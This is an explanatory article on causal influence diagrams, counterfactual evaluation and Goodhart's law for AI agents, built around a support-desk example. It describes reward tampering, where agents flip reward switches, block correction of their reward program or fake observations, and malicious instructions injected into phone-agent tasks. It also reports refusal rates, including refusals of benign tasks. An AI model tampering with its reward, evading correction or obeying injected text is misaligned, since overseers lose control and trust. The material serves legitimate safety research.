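# Causal models of AI agents' decisions, counterfactual evaluation, and detecting when a metric stops tracking its goal

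## Decisions, metrics and causes: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a computer program that observes a situation, chooses an action and often repeats this many times before a task ends. Many current agents run on large language models and answer customers' questions, write code or operate other software. Developers improve an agent by optimising it, which means adjusting it until it scores higher on a quantity they can measure, called the *metric*. The *intended outcome* is what the developers want the agent to bring about, whether or not anyone measures it. The two often differ, usually because the intended outcome is harder to observe.

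Several methods deal with that gap. A causal model shows what the agent's action affects and what else affects the same things. Counterfactual evaluation estimates how well another action, or another agent, would have done. A calibration test compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence should come true. A monitor is a procedure that tracks a signal from an agent or its training and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. All four methods share a few basic terms, which one invented example can introduce.

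### A support agent scored on closed tickets

A company uses an agent to answer customer-support tickets. Half the tickets are easy and half are hard. The agent either investigates the problem or sends a canned reply, a standard text with general advice. Investigating solves 90% of easy tickets and 60% of hard ones. The canned reply solves 70% of easy tickets and 10% of hard ones.

The company wants problems solved, but its software records only whether a ticket stays closed, so the developers optimise the agent for the share of tickets that stay closed. Solved tickets always do, but unsolved tickets also stay closed 20% of the time after an investigation and 90% after a canned reply, because most customers who receive a canned reply give up and do not write again.

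A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The two simplest policies here each take one fixed action, regardless of the ticket.

| Policy | Easy tickets solved | Hard tickets solved | All tickets solved | All tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always investigate | 90% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Always send the canned reply | 70% | 10% | 40% | 94% |

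The last column is calculated from the others. The canned reply solves 40% of tickets, and nine in ten of the 60% it leaves unsolved stay closed anyway, for a total of 94%. Investigating solves 75%, and a fifth of the remaining 25% stay closed anyway, for a total of 80%. The canned reply therefore scores 14 points higher on the metric, even though its share of solved tickets, the intended outcome, is 35 points lower.

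### The graph and the functions behind it

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Four variables are enough for the support desk: the difficulty of the ticket, the agent's action, whether the agent solves the problem, and whether the ticket stays closed. The arrows are these:

- difficulty → action
- difficulty → solved
- action → solved
- action → closed
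- solved → closed

The action affects "closed" by two routes. One goes through solving the problem. The other bypasses it, because a canned reply makes customers give up, so the metric can rise while the intended outcome falls. Omitting an arrow from difficulty to "closed" also assumes that hard and easy tickets reopen equally often, given the same action and result.

The graph gives no quantities; those require a *structural causal model*. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this as having four parts: the modelled variables; background factors, which represent everything the model leaves out; a function for each modelled variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background factor; and a probability distribution over the background factors. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness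 comes from the background factors, which in this version are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

For the support desk, let the background factor behind "solved" be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which serves as the ticket's stubbornness score. The agent solves the ticket if the score is below the success rate for the ticket's difficulty and the agent's action. A hard ticket with a score of 0.35 is solved by an investigation, whose success rate is 0.6, but not by the canned reply, whose rate is 0.1. The function for "closed" works the same way. A solved ticket stays closed, and an unsolved one stays closed if a fresh random number is below 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the action.

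That leaves the function for the action, which is the policy. Everitt and colleagues keep this slot empty until someone picks a policy, and the choice turns the unfinished model into an ordinary structural causal model. (Their graphs mark decisions and utilities with their own kinds of node, and go by the name of causal influence diagrams.)

### Three kinds of causal question

Suppose the company has logs of 1,000 tickets from an earlier version of the agent. The policy that produced such logs is called the *behaviour policy*. In this example, it sent the canned reply to 90% of easy tickets and 10% of hard ones, and investigated the rest.

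| Action in the logs | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned reply | 450, of which 315 solved | 50, of which 5 solved | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Investigation | 50, of which 45 solved | 450, of which 270 solved | 315 of 500 (63%) |

Investigating works better than a canned reply on easy tickets, and far better on hard ones. Yet in the logs, the old agent solved 64% of the tickets that got a canned reply and 63% of those it investigated. Both figures are correct, but the last column alone wrongly suggests that investigating gains nothing, because the old agent gave the canned reply mostly to easy tickets. Difficulty influenced both the action and the result, and the distortion that such a common cause produces is called *confounding*.

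A different question is what would follow if the agent took a given action. To answer it, one sets the action from outside and lets everything else run as before. The notation for this *intervention* is do(action = canned). In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, the intervention replaces the function for the action with a constant and leaves the other functions and the background factors alone. On the graph, the arrow from difficulty to action disappears. Canned replies then go to easy and hard tickets in equal parts, where in the logs they went to a mix of nine to one:

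- P(solved | canned) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64
- P(solved | do(canned)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

For investigations, the same two sums give 0.63 and 0.75. A new policy is also an intervention, but a milder one. It replaces the function that determines the action with another function, which may still depend on the ticket. Everitt and colleagues call this a soft intervention.

Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, argue that systems which recommend or make decisions always face this second kind of question, because a decision is an intervention. They say developers should establish whether their data can answer it before estimating anything. This usually requires that no hidden factor influences both decision and outcome, that every action had some chance of occurring in every kind of case (*overlap*), and that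 one person's outcome does not depend on the decisions made about others. The last condition would fail at the support desk if long investigations kept other customers waiting. The logs above meet all three conditions if they record difficulty. If they do not, a million tickets would show the same misleading 64% and 63% as a thousand. An experiment that assigned actions by coin flip would remove the confounding, but Kern and colleagues note that such data are rare where the stakes are high.

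They also grant that for some decisions a good forecast may be enough. A hospital's decision to discharge a patient, for example, typically doesn't change the course of the disease, so the hospital may only need to predict that course well. The support agent's case is different because its action is a large part of what determines whether the problem goes away.

A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a past case if one thing had been different and the background factors had been the same. For example, a hard ticket got the canned reply and the problem stayed unsolved. Would an investigation have solved it? The logs don't contain the answer, because the ticket received only one of the two treatments, but the structural causal model can be used to calculate a probability. Since the canned reply failed on a hard ticket, the stubbornness score must be above 0.1. An investigation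 would have worked if the score is also below 0.6. The probability of this is (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 56%.

That is a little under the 60% for hard tickets in general, because the canned reply's failure is some evidence that this ticket was harder to solve than the average hard ticket. But the figure assumes that one score governs both actions. A model with a separate, independent score for each action would give every percentage in the example too, but the answer would be 60%. Even a perfect experiment on solution rates could not distinguish the two models, so counterfactuals about single cases need stronger assumptions than forecasts of what a policy will do on average.

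### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that an observed statistical relationship tends to weaken or break down once people rely on it to control something. In the support logs, 834 of the 1,000 tickets stayed closed, and the agent had solved 635 of those, or 76%, so closure looks like a fair sign of success. If a developer then maximizes closures with the two available actions, the agent always sends the canned reply, and only 43% of closed tickets are solved.

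The words "tends to" are needed because optimising a metric does harm only when some of the available ways to raise it bypass the intended outcome. If the developers instead taught the agent to investigate better, so that it solved 70% of hard tickets rather than 60%, an agent that always investigates would close 84% of tickets instead of 80% and solve 80% instead of 75%.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. Charles Goodhart, an economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. In *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. This demand is the amount of money that people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. Results published in 1970 suggested that it was predictable, both for narrow money and for broad money, which also included interest-bearing deposits. This was one of the Bank's arguments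 for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because if the relationship was stable, the Bank could use interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and the equation for predicting it failed within a couple of years of being estimated.

Goodhart attributes much of it to the reform, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, though critics blamed lax monetary policy. In the terms used above, the Bank had measured a relationship under one set of rules and then intervened on those rules. Goodhart also noticed that, across developed countries, the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank preferred as an indicator. In Britain, where the Bank preferred broad money, the equation for narrow money held up. He turned this observation into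 what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

Goodhart's law has been worded in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the 1975 original, in which a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later put it more strongly, writing that when a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The most familiar version is later still. *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* (Hood and Piotrowska) traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, following Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

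Strathern's version fits exam results and hospital waiting times better than it fits the episode behind the law. Britain had no published money targets when Goodhart wrote his footnote. Hotson (2010), an economist who worked under Goodhart at the Bank, dates the first ones to July 1976 in the memoir and history *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. The later targets are also a poor test of the law. Hotson reports that officials knew from the start that they had no statistical model of broad money fit for policy use, so there was no trusted regularity left to collapse.

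Breakdowns can also have different causes. Hood and Piotrowska stress incentives to report numbers creatively, and recall a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a factory that met its target for tons of nails by making one enormous nail. The British banks of 1972 had not doctored any figures, but they had responded to new rules, and the old equation no longer described their behaviour. Goodhart has since studied the case in which people do manipulate a model's input data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse prediction formulas fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their own data at a known cost. Common fitting methods give biased predictions in this setting. They propose judging each candidate formula, during fitting, on the data as people would manipulate them in response to that formula.

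Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy caused by optimisation, and they distinguish four mechanisms. Here, a *Goodhart failure* means that optimising the metric stops improving the intended outcome or makes it worse. A Goodhart effect can occur without a Goodhart failure, since the relationship may weaken while the outcome still improves. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe formal work that separates the cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from those where it does harm, and they name causality as a central question for that work.

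### How the methods depend on one another

Evaluation requires the graph because an analyst can't tell from the logs alone that easy tickets should be compared with easy ones and hard tickets with hard ones. Without the arrows from difficulty to both action and result, the analyst would miss this and estimate 64% for the canned reply instead of 40%. Evaluation also requires records of the intended outcome. At the support desk, these can only come from an *audit*, which directly checks whether the problem was solved on a sample of tickets, independently of the metric.

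A calibration test needs the same records. Suppose an agent always sends the canned reply and gives every ticket a 94% chance of success. It is perfectly calibrated if the testers count closed tickets as successes, but overconfident by 54 percentage points if they count solved tickets.

A monitor needs a signal that moves when the intended outcome does, and a baseline to compare it with. Under the behaviour policy, the agent closed 83% of tickets and solved 64%. If developers replace it with an agent that always sends the canned reply, closures rise to 94% and solutions fall to 40%, so a monitor set to detect a drop in closures raises no alarm. The company can use the graph to see why closures are the wrong signal, the audit to get a better one, and evaluation to estimate the new agent's solution rate, so that it can set a threshold before that agent goes live.

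## How a causal graph represents an agent's decision

The causal graph of the support desk shows what the agent's action affects, but not which variable the agent chooses or which quantity the developers optimise. A *causal influence diagram* adds this information by sorting the variables into three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent the quantities whose expected sum the developers want the agent to maximise. Round nodes represent all other variables. Everitt and colleagues use a definition in which arrows may not form a loop and no arrow may leave a utility node.

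### Two diagrams of the support agent

Drawing the diagram takes four steps:

1. Make the action a decision node with two possible values, "investigate" and "canned reply".
2. Draw an arrow into the action from everything the agent can observe before it chooses. Such an arrow is an *information link*. The only one here comes from difficulty. A variable with no link to the decision is hidden from the agent at that moment, even if the company records it.
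3. Keep the other four arrows of the original causal graph.
4. Add a utility node called "score", worth 1 or 0, with an arrow from the variable that the developers reward.

The last step can go two ways. An arrow from "closed" to "score" gives the *closure diagram*, which matches what the company actually does. An arrow from "solved" to "score" gives the *solution diagram*, which matches what it wants. Everything else is the same. (The score needs its own node because "solved" influences "closed", and a utility node may not influence anything.)

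An information link determines what information a policy can use, but not how the policy uses it. Adding functions for everything except the action, and probabilities for the background factors, turns the diagram into a *structural causal influence model*. Choosing a policy supplies the missing function for the action and produces a structural causal model, which gives the expected score of each action.

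| Ticket and action | Expected score, closure diagram | Expected score, solution diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, canned reply | 97% | 70% |
| Easy, investigation | 92% | 90% |
| Hard, canned reply | 91% | 10% |
| Hard, investigation | 68% | 60% |

An optimal policy takes the action with the higher expected score in each situation. In the closure diagram, it sends everyone the canned reply, and in the solution diagram, it investigates every ticket. Moving one arrow reverses the agent's behaviour, even though the tickets and customers stay the same.

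In this kind of analysis, "incentive" describes what optimal policies have in common and implies nothing about what an agent wants or understands.

### Reading independence from the arrows

Some questions about incentives depend on whether one variable carries information about another. The rule for answering them from the graph alone is *d-separation*. Take two variables and a set of other variables whose values are known, and look at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Three arrangements can occur along a path:

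- In a chain, A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, knowing the common cause B blocks the path.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked from the start, and knowing B, or anything B influences, opens it.

A single block anywhere along a path blocks the whole path. If the known variables block every path between two variables, they d-separate the two. The two variables are then statistically independent given the known ones, whatever functions the model contains.

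The support desk's graph contains all three arrangements. Difficulty is the middle of a fork between the action and "solved", which caused the confounding in the old logs. "Solved" is the middle of a chain from difficulty to "closed". Once an analyst knows the action and whether the agent solved the problem, difficulty gives no further information about closure.

"Solved" is also a collider, because difficulty and the action both influence it. Suppose the agent chose its actions by coin flip, so that easy tickets made up half of the tickets given each action. Easy tickets would make up 87.5% of those solved by a canned reply and 60% of those solved by an investigation. Looking only at solved tickets therefore creates an association between difficulty and the action, even though the coin flip made them independent.

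### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt and colleagues analyse four concepts for diagrams with one decision. Their paper introduces the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive, and takes value of information and value of control from earlier work in decision analysis. In the table below, X is the variable in question, and a directed path follows the arrows.

| Concept | Definition | Test on the graph |
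|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X before the decision raises the highest expected utility the agent can reach. | With a link from X to the decision added, the decision and the other observations do not d-separate X from the utilities that the decision affects. |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in at least some circumstances. | With uninformative links deleted, a directed path runs from X to the decision. |
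| Value of control | Letting the agent also choose the function that sets X raises the highest expected utility it can reach. | With uninformative links deleted, a directed path runs from X to a utility. |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision affects expected utility by way of X. | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. |

An information link is uninformative if the decision and the remaining observations d-separate its source from the utilities that the decision affects. Deleting such links does not lower the maximum expected utility, because some optimal policy ignores them. The value-of-information test applies only to variables that the decision does not influence, since adding a link from any other variable to the decision would create a cycle.

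Difficulty has value of control in both diagrams, because the agent would score higher if every ticket were easy. But difficulty has no instrumental control incentive, because the agent's action can't change it. In the solution diagram, "closed" has neither, because no path leads from it to the score.

The definition of the instrumental control incentive needs one formula. Let *d* be an alternative decision, and let X_d be the value that X would take under *d*. U_{X_d} is the utility that results if X takes that value while the agent's real decision stays in force everywhere else. The incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

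E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

In the closure diagram, the optimal policy sends canned replies. If *d* is an investigation and X is "solved", the formula describes a hypothetical case where customers receive the canned reply and give up as readily as before, but the agent solves their problems as often as it would by investigating. Closures would rise from 94% to 97.5%, so even an agent optimised for closures has an instrumental control incentive on solving problems.

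A larger effect outweighs that incentive. If the canned reply's solution rates stayed the same but customers stopped giving up and reopened unsolved tickets as often as they do after an investigation, closures would fall from 94% to 52%. The path through solving problems accounts for 3.5 points and the path that bypasses it accounts for 42, but the arrows in the graph look the same for both. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes measuring how strongly an agent's behaviour responds to an incentive, which requires experiments or a simulation.

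### What the graphical tests prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one choice produces it. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph that passes "admits" the incentive.

A variable can pass the test for value of information without the agent having an incentive to observe it. Difficulty passes in both diagrams, but in each the best action is the same for easy and hard tickets, so an agent that couldn't see difficulty would do just as well. Suppose instead that an investigation solved 99% of easy tickets rather than 90%. The agent optimised for closures would then investigate easy tickets, 99.2% of which would stay closed, and continue sending the canned reply to hard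 ones. Difficulty would then be worth observing, even though the arrows in the diagram would be the same.

The model used to prove completeness can also be quite artificial. In the proof for instrumental control incentives in Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are zero. This shows that the incentive is possible, but doesn't show how often it arises. Carey, who also co-wrote the paper with Everitt, concludes that the tests can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one.

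Another limitation is that the definitions refer to optimal policies. A trained agent may have a worse policy, for example because its training ended early or never included the best action. It might then ignore a real incentive, or respond to something that offers no advantage. The tests are more useful for working out which behaviour further optimisation could favour than for predicting what a particular agent does now.

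### A grade predictor that responds to race

One of the two main examples in Everitt and colleagues' paper is a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not race. Its decision is the predicted grade, and its utility is accuracy. The diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
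- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

Under the diagram's assumptions, gender has no effect on schooling or grades. Given the predicted grade and the high school, gender is d-separated from accuracy, so the test deletes its information link as uninformative. The link from the high school stays because the school is informative about education and therefore about the grade. That leaves a directed path from race through the high school to the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

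Under a standard definition of fairness, a policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute if each applicant would have had the same chance of each prediction had the attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If gender has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair with respect to gender, but the model still receives gender as an input, and a particular trained model may use it.

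Everitt and colleagues fix this by withholding the high school from the model, which removes the path from race to the prediction. Withholding it may also make the predictions less accurate, because the school was informative.

The repair also shows why value of information must be distinguished from response incentives. In the original diagram, race has no value of information because the high school already gives all the information about grades that race could. The model still has an incentive to respond to race through the school. The repair removes that incentive but gives race value of information. If the university later adds an input that correlates with race, the model would therefore have a reason to use it.

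This analysis depends on the arrows being right. If gender did affect grades, for instance through the choice of courses, the graph would admit a response incentive on gender too. Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow from how developers design the agent and its objective. In the university example, this holds for the arrows into the prediction and into accuracy, since the developers choose the model's inputs and how to score it. But the arrow from race to high school and the missing arrow from gender to grades are claims about society that require evidence.

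Carey adds that the graph may be unnecessary if an analyst has enough experimental data to measure a property such as counterfactual fairness directly. Graph-based tests help most when experts know which variables affect which, but not by how much.

### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

The second example is a system that chooses posts to show to a user and earns utility from clicks. It bases its choice on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks means that the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that if emotional users click more predictably, the system could earn more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

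The user's original opinions have value of control because some users are more profitable than others, but the system can't change what the user believed before it showed them anything. Unlike value of control, the older concept, an instrumental control incentive exists only if the system can influence the variable.

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the objective. The system now earns utility from clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This leaves no path from the influenced opinions to utility. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to show posts the user likes.

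The repair works only if the click predictor forecasts what the user would click with their original opinions. Ordinary click records don't show this, because by the tenth post the previous nine have already influenced the user. A predictor trained on these records would include the effect of changed opinions, which would restore the path through the training data. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post on its own.

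In Carey's later, more exact version of the requirement, the system earns utility from the clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's preferences. This quantity is counterfactual, so experiments can't determine it without further assumptions. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who give one set of assumptions under which gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction reveal the hidden opinions.

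Even with a perfect predictor, the system may change opinions as a side effect, because a video that the user already wanted to click on may also be persuasive. Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable by more than a set amount relative to a chosen baseline policy. A graph admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, as they are in the repaired recommender.

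Developers who want to limit the side effect can add a penalty for moving opinions away from the baseline. The penalty creates a new path from opinions to utility, which gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions where they were. Carey argues that removing the original path is better if the worry is manipulation by the recommender, because users can still discover new interests, but that a penalty is better if the recommender should counter outside influences, such as political extremists who post their own content.

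The answer can also depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program estimates the expected reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as the agent and the reward as its utility, the next state lies on a path from action to utility, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. If the modeller treats only the final step as the agent and the estimate as its utility, the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the program and its effects on the world are the same. Including the policy as a variable in the graph may help settle which drawing is right, though Carey notes that such graphs also depend on modelling choices.

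### Tampering with the reward

So far, the score has been a fixed function of its input variables. In practice, a computer program computes it, and an agent may be able to affect that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this possibility for agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. The paper adds the reward program to the diagram as a variable. The designers want the agent to earn reward through the path action → state of the world → reward, but the new variable creates another path, action → reward program → reward.

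At the support desk, an agent with write access to the reporting software could take that second path by changing the rule for counting a ticket as closed. Sending canned replies is not tampering in this sense, because it raises the score without changing that rule.

The worked example is a small grid on which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user standing on one square corrects the program if the agent walks there. Two other squares are switches that flip the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both switches to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

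One way to prevent this is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward program, so that it gains nothing if a later program gives higher rewards. But its future actions will still depend on the later program, and designers have to decide whether the agent should take that into account.

| Design | Optimal behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
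| Plans with the current program and anticipates later changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Plans with the current program and ignores later changes to it | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

The middle design protects the program from both tampering and correction, so the original mistake stays in place. The third design allows correction because the agent plans as if its current program will govern all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the program, assuming that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the program itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, other parties can read the program, because the agent could then gain by changing it to persuade them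 that it will cooperate.

Another approach treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants. The agent then has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may have a reason to gather more. Everitt and colleagues note that it could do so by undesirable methods, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

An agent can also falsify the reward program's inputs without changing the program itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The causal path now runs from the action through the relationship between world and observation to the reward. The proposed remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw observations. If the agent needs accurate beliefs to plan, it gains nothing from fake pictures. This works only if the reward program can correctly interpret those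 beliefs and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

Everitt and colleagues say that these incentives matter mainly for agents capable enough to exploit them, but that the diagrams don't show how capable an agent must be to do so. The remedies also don't improve a badly chosen reward. A support agent rewarded for a tamper-proof count of closed tickets would still send canned replies to everyone.

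### More than one decision

The grid agent acts many times, but the four tests apply to a single decision. With several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens to the code 9-9. An agent that has set the first digit to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but an agent that has set the first to 8 has none, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

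Carey therefore distinguishes between incentives that exist under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, and at least one policy. To check a given decision, an analyst can treat the other decisions as ordinary variables and apply the single-decision test. If the test finds no incentive, none can arise in any of the four senses. Because this result covers policies that are not optimal at the other decisions, it also relaxes the assumption that the agent acts optimally throughout.

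A model of repeated decisions must specify what the agent remembers. Researchers usually solve the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its situation, by giving the agent a running summary of everything it has observed, updated by the rules of probability. Many real agents keep no such summary. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, propose a model in which the agent remembers only what the graph provides.

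Benthall and Lujan start with a structural causal influence model and add constraints on which actions are available in each situation, as well as open inputs, which are variables with neither a function nor a probability distribution. The modeller makes the process repeat by connecting the variables at the end of one period to the open inputs of the next and choosing a variable that determines how much later utility counts. Memory is then a variable like any other. In one of their examples, a consumer decides how much to spend, what to record about an income source that can't be observed directly, and how precisely to preserve the record, with more utility deducted for greater precision. They argue that a partially observable Markov decision process can't represent this, because the agent in such a process doesn't choose how its beliefs are formed.

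The open inputs also let an analyst join separate models. Suppose one model covers an agent's first decision, another covers its second, and the two share a few "bridge" variables. If the second decision and its observations d-separate the bridge from the second model's utilities, the analyst can solve the second model for each value of the bridge, then use the results to solve the first. With 1,000 possible policies for each decision and ten values of the bridge, the analyst examines about 11,000 cases instead of a million.

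The bridge must include every effect that matters later. If a canned reply today leaves a problem unsolved and makes the customer less willing to answer questions tomorrow, a bridge that records only whether the problem is solved will give the wrong answer. Benthall and Lujan make the same point with a consumer whose spending reduces savings and also forms a habit. Their formal results cover a single agent, and their examples come from economics, not from tests on AI systems.

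None of these extensions fully handles causal relationships that change as events unfold. One support ticket may lead the agent to ask for a log file, while another goes to a technician, whose workload then affects how long the customer waits. Each branch has variables that don't exist on the other, but a fixed graph must include all of them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues concede that such cases are hard to represent in causal diagrams. Carey suggests using trees that branch with each event, and leaves graphical tests for them to future work.

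### Agents that draft their own diagrams

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent draw the diagram, whereas a person draws it in all the earlier examples. Before starting a task, a language model receives the instruction and the list of available actions, then builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. The diagram's utility nodes cover both helpfulness, such as completing the task, and safety, such as avoiding a privacy violation. Another function checks the diagram for loops, disconnected parts and other structural errors.

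The software then converts the diagram to text and puts it at the start of the agent's prompt. At each step, the agent identifies where it is in the diagram and reasons about the likely consequences before acting. Afterwards, it may revise the diagram based on what it observed.

Hahm and colleagues compared the method with existing prompts that tell the agent to consider safety, using four language models from 2024 and three sets of tasks. In MobileSafetyBench, agents operate an emulated Android phone, and the main comparison used 35 risky tasks and 35 low-risk ones. RedCode-Exec contains 4,050 cases in which the agent is asked to run or write harmful code. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign ones.

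On the phone tasks, the method raised the refusal rate of agents using GPT-4o by 54 percentage points, to 80%. On RedCode-Exec, it raised refusals and reduced successful attacks for every model:

| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, with diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
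| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The improvement on AgentHarm was smaller, since many of its tasks are so openly harmful that the existing prompt already led to frequent refusals.

Without revisions to the diagram, refusals fell from 80% to 37% on the phone tasks but only from 46.9% to 46.4% on the code tasks in RedCode-Exec. Hahm and colleagues explain that harmful code is usually visible in the initial request, whereas risks on the phone often emerge during the task. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the agent can learn only from the message history that the friend is planning a theft.

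The safer agents cost about three times as much per action as agents given the comparison prompts, although using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec with almost no change in the results. Success on low-risk phone tasks fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading messages. Performance on AgentHarm's benign tasks also fell, but Hahm and colleagues defend some of those refusals as cautious, since the benign tasks resemble the harmful ones and include buying distilled water on the dark web.

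It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the causal structure, because the main comparisons don't include an agent that uses the same amount of extra computation for safety without drawing a diagram. The method has the model reason about the diagram but doesn't apply the graphical tests for incentives.

The checking function also does not establish that the arrows are true. This weakness showed up in ten further phone tasks, in which messages or posts contained malicious instructions. GPT-4o agents resisted seven of the ten attacks with diagrams and one without. But Gemini 1.5 Pro agents resisted only one with diagrams and none without, and Qwen2.5-72B agents resisted three either way. Hahm and colleagues found that the malicious instructions sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

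## What the agent itself treats as cause and effect

The closure diagram predicts that the support agent will send canned replies because most customers who receive one give up. But the agent may send them only out of habit from training, and keep sending them after customers stop giving up. A designer's graph predicts behaviour in new conditions only if the agent acts as though the graph were true. One way to check is to change how the environment works and see whether the policy changes.

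### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary causal graph leaves out the functions that connect its variables. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds them as *mechanism nodes*. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism node that determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. The action's mechanism node is the policy. The one for "closed" contains the share of unsolved tickets that stay closed after each action. An arrow from that node to the policy means the agent would reply differently if customers reacted differently.

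Changing a mechanism differs from changing an ordinary variable because the agent's policy can adapt to the new mechanism. For example, if customers in general begin to reopen more tickets and the developers retrain the agent, its policy can change in response. If a supervisor reopens just one ticket by hand, the policy is already in place and can't adapt.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice on the floor sends it the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and choosing left with probability 30%. If the cheese is on the left in 90% of later trials, or if the ice begins to reverse 75% of moves, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will go left, so arrows run to its policy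 from the mechanisms for both its position and the cheese's location.

### A causal test for agency

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own isn't an agent either, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process meets the definition.

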